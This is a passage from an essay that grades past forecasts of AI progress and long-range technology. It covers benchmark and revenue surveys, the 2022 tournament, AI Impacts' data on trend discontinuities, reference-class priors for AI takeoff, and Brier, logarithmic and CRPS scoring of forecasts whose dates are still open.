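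Outdated starting figures explain some of the other errors. The survey listed the best Cybench score as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. For revenue, the organisers used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median respondent's growth factor of 3.4 to that number would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, still more than a quarter too low. Many respondents said they were extending growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

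Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. On each of the five tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. This is a weak check of calibration because everyone was predicting the same few outcomes, so a single surprise makes many people's ranges miss the true value at once.

Forecasting questions can be hard to resolve even when the criteria are written in advance. For example, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for how much its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI replaced the rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. But Epoch AI counted it as a "yes" because it judged that a later model met the old definition.

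### Did the people who expect human-level AI soon do better?

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher test scores than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score across the five tests was −0.014, against +0.059 for the later group. Accuracy scores on the survey's leaderboard run from about −6 to 2, so this gap is tiny. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

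In this survey, a year of results gave almost no reason to prefer either view, partly because people disagree about what test scores mean as well as how fast they will rise. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI will take several decades. Someone with Erdil's view can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how close AGI is.

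The comparison also covers a narrow range of views. Since 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, most of those with "later" dates expected them in the 2030s. The survey provides very little evidence about people who think takeoff will never happen. Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also had no clear advantage on the questions closest to their argument. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they did worst relative to other respondents on RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure the automation of AI research, because they expected faster progress than occurred.

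### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts up to three years ahead. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what AI later achieved.

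| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models drove all four of these outcomes, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake, about how fast language models would improve, than four separate ones. Their probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four outcomes would happen only if the outcomes had been independent.

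The domain experts did better on AI because they expected faster progress, but experts were too optimistic about some other technologies, more so than superforecasters. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much. Over all the resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. So the experts' lead on AI may come partly from a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

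Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the extended trend.

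The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The result for 2025 was similar, though it involved different people and a different long-range belief.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys every month. The panel includes 339 experts, such as computer scientists and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the survey questions are still open, but some have resolved or nearly resolved.

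In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, who is on the panel, gives an even higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. The experts were clearly wrong on the question as asked, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five of only 15 problems, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. A commenter added that earlier models had already solved three different problems between them.

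The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are more informative because they can be compared with the earlier trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. These predictions imply that the horizon doubles about every seven months, almost exactly the trend from 2019 to 2025. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. In under three weeks, the longest measured horizon had risen by most of the amount that experts and superforecasters expected for the rest of the year.

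The experts' longer-range answers imply a sharp slowdown. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, although at the old pace a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours by September 2027. The superforecasters' median was 2028. Superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in 2022, but by spring 2026 they expected slightly faster progress on this test than the experts did. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

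Todd compared other panel forecasts with events and found that most of these were also too low. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, predicting a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

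The largest errors concerned mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. The panel was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would help solve one by 2040. As Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. The panel will score reasonably well on this question because it put the probability above half, but the score won't reflect that the solution came 14 years before the deadline.

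Some of the panel's numbers can't be used as forecasts. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that one question asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The panel's report presented the answers as if they were probabilities of rapid progress. Someone who is sure progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid should answer 25%.

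### Individual scorecards

Cotra came third among the 421 respondents to the survey on 2025, but reported in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence having overestimated almost every test score. Cotra also reported predicting only about $17 billion in revenue, which was too low by almost half.

In January 2026, the same newsletter published Cotra's predictions for that year, including ten tasks in five areas. For each area, Cotra chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of December and a harder one she put at about 20%. In August, Cotra assessed them in Planned Obsolescence (2026) with help from two AI models.

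| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | On track | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done |
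| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make a long game of high quality | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. If the stated probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August it had completed three of the easier ones, and one harder one was in dispute because AI had produced the mathematics but might not be able to write it up well. That is close to the year-end count that well-calibrated forecasts would produce. It suggests faster progress than predicted only because four and a half months remained, and ten tasks are too few to confirm this. As Cotra noted, tasks that are easy to specify are also easier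 for AI, so the list probably overstates AI's abilities.

The State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. Each year it publishes around ten predictions for the next twelve months, then grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. The most recent set did worst on fully correct predictions, with two out of ten. The predictions have no stated probabilities, so these percentages can't show calibration. Being right half the time could reflect excellent forecasting of unlikely events or poor forecasting of likely ones.

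Many of the report's errors run in the opposite direction from the others in this record. In 2018, its authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would explicitly become part of the US–China trade war within a year, and in 2023 they predicted a training run costing more than $1 billion. They marked both wrong, although chips were central to US export controls by 2022 and, by their account, the second prediction also came true later. Through the 2024 edition, with half credit for partly correct predictions, those about products and company behaviour scored 75% and those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%, though investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each.

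### Test scores and real-world effects

The record only partly supports the common view that AI improves on tests as fast as optimists predict but becomes useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Test scores for 2025 were on the whole close to the median forecast, but revenue grew much faster than almost anyone expected, and workers' use of AI also rose faster than expected. Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. Most of them expected no large effects on economic output or employment by 2026, and Todd judges that they were right.

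The pattern depends more on who has to act than on whether an effect happens outside a laboratory. Companies can buy a useful product within weeks. Voters' priorities and government policy take longer to change, large mergers take longer to complete, and all three depend on much besides AI. A forecaster's good record on test scores is therefore a poor guide to how well they can predict the political parts of a scenario.

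Groups also differ in the size and direction of their errors. In Todd's comparison, the public and superforecasters underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies usually overestimated it. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, according to its writers' own grading.

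### Did progress speed up, or did people extrapolate badly?

Forecasts can be too low because progress sped up after forecasters correctly extended the old trend, or because the trend held and they extended it badly. Comparing the outcome with a mechanical extrapolation from the data available when the forecasts were made can distinguish the two. An outcome above the extrapolation suggests that progress sped up or jumped. If the outcome matches it, the forecasters should have done better.

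Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* dates a possible acceleration in AI capabilities to around April 2024. That acceleration can't explain why forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave such low probabilities to the MMLU result, because GPT-4 had already reached its high score in 2023.

Todd describes two mistakes behind forecasts from early 2025 that were too low. It was unclear then whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the older one. Todd also misjudged low test scores. When steady progress multiplies a score, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to expect a further gain of only two points. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts after that. This fits a single change to a steeper trend that people were slow to accept.

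The results of 2026 are harder to explain in that way. In January, Cotra predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She had raised this estimate from less than 20 hours in case the faster trend was real. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, up from just under five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. To grow from five hours to 24 in a year, the horizon would have to double about every five months, and to reach 100 hours it would have to double in less than three months each time.

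The measurement behind this revision was very imprecise. METR's test had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and its 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no progress to nearly four doublings. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index gave no similar reason for a revision. Cotra had predicted that the index would rise from 154 to 169 over 2026, in line with its recent trend, and the AI Futures Project's figure of 161 in mid-2026 was close to that path.

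## What does history show about forecasts decades ahead and about sudden breaks in technology?

Graders have judged from 14% to 76% of long-range technology forecasts correct, and much of that gap comes from differences in their grading rules. Sudden breaks in technological trends are uncommon, but AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once. None of them involved a technology that does its own research, so the starting probability for takeoff depends heavily on which past cases are used for comparison.

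### Why long-range accuracy is hard to measure

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises. Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could mean a machine that passes IQ tests but does nothing else. Another predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet met that description depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

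Most of the forecasters gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Usually, nobody had also made forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the trend, for comparison, so we can't tell whether the questions were hard. Few organisers planned to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study from a team that had done one of the more transparent earlier ones, and found its results hard to learn from too.

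### Political forecasts over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoided several of these problems because it used probabilities that Tetlock had collected decades earlier on fairly precise questions. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered the same question and a similar one about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

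On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average squared error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. Specialists also beat a formula that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), though both groups beat the formula. Errors grew on both topics as forecasts looked further ahead, but two and a half times as fast for borders. Some things can therefore be predicted 25 years ahead, and expertise helps in predicting some of them.

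The study is small. Only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. The probability scale had no step between 0 and 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also checked how the scores would change under different histories. If Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, the specialists' lead would have been larger, and a nuclear war would have erased that lead.

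The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a better chance of being right. The specialists did well mainly at telling likely nuclear powers from unlikely ones, and for that they could study existing weapons programmes and countries that had already built a bomb. Forecasters of AI takeoff have no earlier cases to study.

### Four gradings of technology forecasts

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 predictions about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated each prediction they felt qualified to judge from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as real if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype of it, sold it, or used it, even experimentally. The average rating was 0.76. Kott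 and Perconti compare this result with earlier studies by Albright (2002), Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), and Fye and colleagues (2013).

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military technology (Kott and Perconti) | 20–30 | A working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Technology in 2000, forecast in 1967 (Albright) | 33 | Graders' judgment | About 80% for computing and communications, under 50% for other fields |
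| 18 scenarios for mental health care (Parente and Anderson-Parente) | 30 | Happened or not, as predicted | 72% |
| Mixed technologies (Fye and colleagues) | 11 or more | Happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

The 76% and the 14% measure different things. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast had to come true between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it arrived. They also left out predictions too vague to assess, and they did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. They were strict in one respect, because they treated "possible if research goes well" as a prediction that it would happen.

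The stricter rule suits takeoff forecasts better, because people use them to decide how soon to act. In *AI 2027*, takeoff begins 21 months into the story, so the rule would allow an error of about six months.

In two of the studies, information technology was easier to forecast than other technology. Military predictions about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright attributes the similar pattern in the 1967 forecasts to computers already getting steadily cheaper and better, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. This gives some support to trend forecasts for AI, but not to takeoff forecasts.

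### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, paid the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by three science fiction writers. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so their predictions had not been selected for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and marked each prediction as right, as wrong, or as ambiguous or a near miss. The table shows the counts from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" predictions went beyond the trends of their time or were unusually detailed.

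| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the third group | Share right, counting it as wrong | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. He also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. The three writers were guessing casually, whereas people who forecast advanced AI today have spent thousands of hours studying evidence and give probabilities for their predictions. Karnofsky argues that even a record like the three writers' would be good enough to take predictions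 of transformative AI seriously.

The blogger Dan Luu objects that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which should count as misses, and that Arb marked as correct some statements that predicted nothing. One said that computers "may well" foster human creativity, and another was a string of questions about computers in sport. Luu graded predictions by a different group, taken from Wikipedia's list of futurists, strictly as written. The three futurists with enough gradable predictions were right 3%, 7% and 10% of the time. People with deep knowledge of their field did much better, but Luu had picked them from memory, which favours people known for being right.

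Luu also doubts that more effort helps if a forecast depends on a number nobody knows. In one influential model that Karnofsky relied on, different assumptions about the future price of computing power changed the estimated chance of transformative AI from 34% to 88%.

Some disagreement between graders is unavoidable. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an OpenAI model grade predictions from one Asimov article. Its grades matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had extracted, even though Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the grades closer.

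Karnofsky's modest conclusion mostly still holds. Even on the harsher count, Asimov and Clarke were right more than a third of the time about a world decades away, so such predictions are worth considering. But most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb assigned those the writer's average time horizon. The exercise therefore mainly tested predictions of whether things would happen, while forecasting takeoff also requires predicting when.

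### Past predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, drawn from a collection of statements going back to 1950. They compared the predictions by year, by the predictor's expertise and by how far ahead the date was. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Sarma and colleagues noted that the experts' dates were no different from those of non-experts.

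If people in the 1960s and the 2000s both predicted human-level AI in about twenty years, their dates probably reflected something other than the state of the technology. The predictions were also scattered over many decades, so most of them had to be wrong no matter when human-level AI arrived. All the predicted dates that had passed by 2012 were wrong, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because expired predictions of any invention are all wrong until it appears. Today's forecasters can also use measurements of AI ability that did not exist in 2012, and many of their dates are only a few years away. The study is a good reason to ignore a date given without an argument, but it can't show whether a particular argument is wrong.

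### How AI Impacts measured breaks

AI Impacts, a research group, approached takeoff from another direction by asking how often technologies have improved abruptly. The researchers collected suggestions of sudden progress, found historical data for 38 related trends, and compared each new record with the previous one:

discontinuity in years = (new record − old record) / previous yearly progress − years between the records

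They called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, give a simple example. For decades, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986, physicists found a ceramic that worked at about 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one worked at about 93. At the old rate, that rise of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so the discontinuity is 140 years. The result depends on the assumed rate: if the earlier trend had been 0.8 kelvin a year, the same discovery would have been only about 72 years ahead of the trend.

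The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before, so this was both a jump and a steeper trend. Physicists had not expected it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that they had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin.

AI Impacts found at least one large and robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). Ten events produced these discontinuities, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. Penicillin and the printing press, despite their fame, did not qualify on the measures the researchers chose. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a discontinuity equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

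The 32% is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain breaks. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates about 4 in 50, or 8%. Sempere counted 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies and assumed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests.

Grace's account suggests why some of the jumps happened. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. When they managed it in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Someone who had followed aircraft speed and range separately could have seen the jump coming. If AI has to reach some threshold before it can do research without people, steady progress could likewise cause a sudden change in the pace of research once AI reaches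 it.

For takeoff, lasting changes in the rate of progress matter more than single jumps. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a large jump in AI ability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

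A curve that fits past acceleration can still give bad forecasts, as the history of ship sizes shows. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships. But the warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve fitted to that acceleration, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The same curve implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. In fact, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

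### Which past cases are comparable?

A forecaster who turns such a record into a starting probability for takeoff has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as similar. If an event has probability *f* in each period, the chance of at least one event in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. The table applies this formula to the next ten years.

| Reference class | Past frequency | Chance in ten years |
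|---|---|---|
| Technological trends | 0.1% a year for a large, robust discontinuity | 1% |
| World economic growth, counted in years | 2 new growth modes in 2 million years | 0.001% |
| World economic growth, counted in doublings | 2 new growth modes in about 25 doublings | 4% |
| No outside cases, only AI itself | No takeoff in 70 years of research | 12% |

The second and third rows use the same two events from Hanson's economic history, the starts of farming and industry, but their results differ by a factor of about 4,000. The economy hardly grew for almost all of the two million years, so counting in years makes change look nearly impossible. Counting in doublings assumes that a new growth mode becomes more likely as the economy grows. The economy now doubles about every twenty years, so a decade contains about half a doubling.

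The last row uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible yearly probability as equally likely before looking at any data. After 70 years without the event, the rule gives a 10/81, or 12%, chance of seeing it in the next ten. Nothing in this calculation is specific to AI, and the answer would be the same for any event that had not happened in 70 years.

The figure in the technology row also depends on the question. AI Impacts found that about 14% of all progress in the trends it studied came from large, robust discontinuities. Someone asking how likely AI is to pass human level during such a jump would start from 14% instead of 1%, or from a lower figure to allow for how the trends were chosen.

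The rows also measure different events. A jump in one technology could happen without takeoff, and takeoff inside a laboratory might not affect the world economy for some time. The count in doublings seems the most useful of the four because economic growth also involved a feedback loop, in which larger economies supported more people, who had more ideas. But two events are a very small sample, so the 4% figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

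The starting probability matters a great deal unless the later evidence is overwhelming. Two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether takeoff is likely because they started from different probabilities. For example, evidence that is ten times as likely if takeoff is coming as if it isn't would raise a starting probability of 1% to 9%, one of 4% to 29%, and one of 12% to 58%.

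### Does a self-improving technology have any precedent?

Many people who expect takeoff would reject the whole table. An AI that does AI research would speed up the process that produced it, whereas a longer bridge or a faster aeroplane does not help design the next one. On this view, no past technology is a fair comparison, and forecasters should reason directly from the feedback loop.

The difference is a good reason to give the record of bridges and aeroplanes less weight. But rejecting the comparison only removes evidence against takeoff and adds none for it. The forecaster then has to rely on models of the feedback loop, and in Tadepalli's simulations plausible inputs led to an intelligence explosion only about half the time.

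Broader versions of the argument also have a poor record. Since 1990, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued that better technology speeds up further improvement, so growth accelerates. Luu found that Kurzweil applied this idea to almost every field, from computing to life expectancy, and that growth usually fell short of his predictions. In 2001, for example, he predicted that within a decade people's remaining life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. A forecast about AI research alone makes a narrower claim with a clearer mechanism, so Kurzweil's failures are only weak evidence against it, though they do show how easily someone can believe in a feedback loop without checking how strong it is.

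Nuclear weapons could be predicted from physics but not from past trends in explosives. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power for the same weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for the same weight. Physicists could calculate before the first test that a chain reaction was possible because they had measured quantities such as the number of neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. For AI takeoff, the corresponding quantity is how much further progress each improvement in AI research produces, and current estimates of it are too uncertain to determine whether the process would sustain itself.

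## How can a forecast be scored while its date is still open?

Evaluators can score forecasts of takeoff's date before takeoff happens, because each year without it counts against the people who gave that year a high probability. But a single event is weak evidence about who forecasts well, and common ways of choosing which questions to score favor people who predict early dates.

### Two scores that reward honest probabilities

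Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, which is the obvious method, rewards exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus illustrates this with a forecast of whether a fair die will land on six. Someone who states the true chance, about 17%, scores 0.17 if a six comes up and 0.83 if it doesn't, which averages 0.72. Someone who states 5% averages 0.80, so forecasters do better by understating the chance.

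Proper scoring rules remove this incentive. Forecasters mostly use two. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome (1 or 0). The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. The table gives average results for the die.

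| Stated chance of a six | Probability given to the outcome (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Logarithmic penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | 0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | 0.139 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | 0.50 |

If the true probability is *q*, the expected Brier penalty for a forecast of *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. The expected logarithmic penalty, −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also smallest when *p* = *q*.

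The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on very unlikely events. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster calls it impossible and another gives it 1 in 400. On average, the forecaster who called it impossible gets the better Brier score, because 0 is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is. Jewson finds this so counterintuitive that he thinks meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who called an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

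*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) argues more moderately that the choice of scoring rule should depend on what the forecast is for. The logarithmic score also has a weakness, because one surprise can outweigh hundreds of ordinary results. On Metaculus, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves a forecaster's logarithmic score by 0.009 if they are right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong. The platform limits the penalty by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

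The logarithmic score seems the better choice for takeoff forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that it suits people who need to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, and a government should prepare differently for a 3% yearly chance of takeoff than for a 0.01% chance. The score is also convenient because the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic penalties is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts.

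### Scoring "not yet"

A complete forecast of an arrival date is a probability distribution over time. Let F(*t*) be the probability that the event has happened by time *t*. The probability that it has not happened by then is 1 − F(*t*), which includes any chance that it never happens.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has had the outcome being studied, and they call such data right-censored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) solves it by censoring the forecast in the same way as the data. If observation stops at the end of 2026, the method merges all later dates in the forecast into one outcome, "not yet". If the event has not happened by then, the logarithmic penalty is −ln(1 − F(2026)), where F(2026) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by the end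 of 2026. If it has happened, the penalty depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the time when it happened.

Suppose two people forecast the same milestone:

| | By the end of 2026 | During 2027 | During 2028 | During 2029 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 20% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 35% |
| Late forecaster | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 82% |

If the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2026, the early forecaster's penalty is −ln 0.80, or 0.22, and the late forecaster's is −ln 0.97, or 0.03. The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.80, or about 1.2, in favor of the late forecaster. This is weak evidence, since someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should now put only 55% on the late one.

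If 2027 also passes without the milestone, the ratio becomes 0.93/0.60, or about 1.6. This replaces the earlier ratio of 1.2 and should not be multiplied by it, because it already accounts for the milestone not arriving by the end of 2026.

Suppose the milestone comes in 2028. The early forecaster gave that year 15% and the late forecaster gave it 5%, so the final ratio is 3 in favor of the early forecaster. The early forecaster fell slightly behind over the previous two years but more than makes up the loss, because by the start of 2028 their forecast implied a 25% chance for that year (15/60), against about 5% for the late forecaster (5/93). If the milestone had still not come by the end of 2029, the ratio would have been 2.3 in favor of the late forecaster. The ratio of 1.6 at the end of 2027 was weak grounds for declaring the early forecaster wrong, since a single event could reverse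 it.

### Numerical forecasts and near misses

The logarithmic score gives no credit for near misses. A forecaster who split all their probability between 2027 and 2029 would get an infinite penalty if the event came in 2028, just like someone who was certain it would come in 2060. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give credit for being close. If *t* is the actual value, the penalty is

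CRPS = ∫ (F(*s*) − 1[*s* ≥ *t*])² d*s*

where 1[*s* ≥ *t*] is 1 if *s* is at least *t* and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is the Brier penalty for the question "will the value be at most *s*?", added up over every possible *s*. The result is in the same units as the quantity itself. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is just the size of the error.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) scores forecasts of dates that are still open by adding up the penalty only as far as a fixed cutoff. In the example above, with one threshold at the end of each year, the early forecaster's penalty through 2027 is 0.20² + 0.40², or 0.20 years, and the late forecaster's is 0.006. If the milestone comes in 2028 and the cutoff is the end of 2029, the early forecaster's penalty is 0.53 and the late forecaster's is 1.45, so the early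 forecaster again scores better.

The CRPS also works for quantities such as next year's longest time horizon, but which forecast scores better can depend on the units. Suppose METR measures a horizon of 40 hours after one person predicted 20 and another predicted 70. The lower prediction is closer in hours (off by 20 rather than 30), but the higher one is closer in doublings (off by 0.8 rather than 1). Doublings make more sense for a quantity that grows exponentially, but the organisers should choose the units before they see the result.

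### How many events it takes

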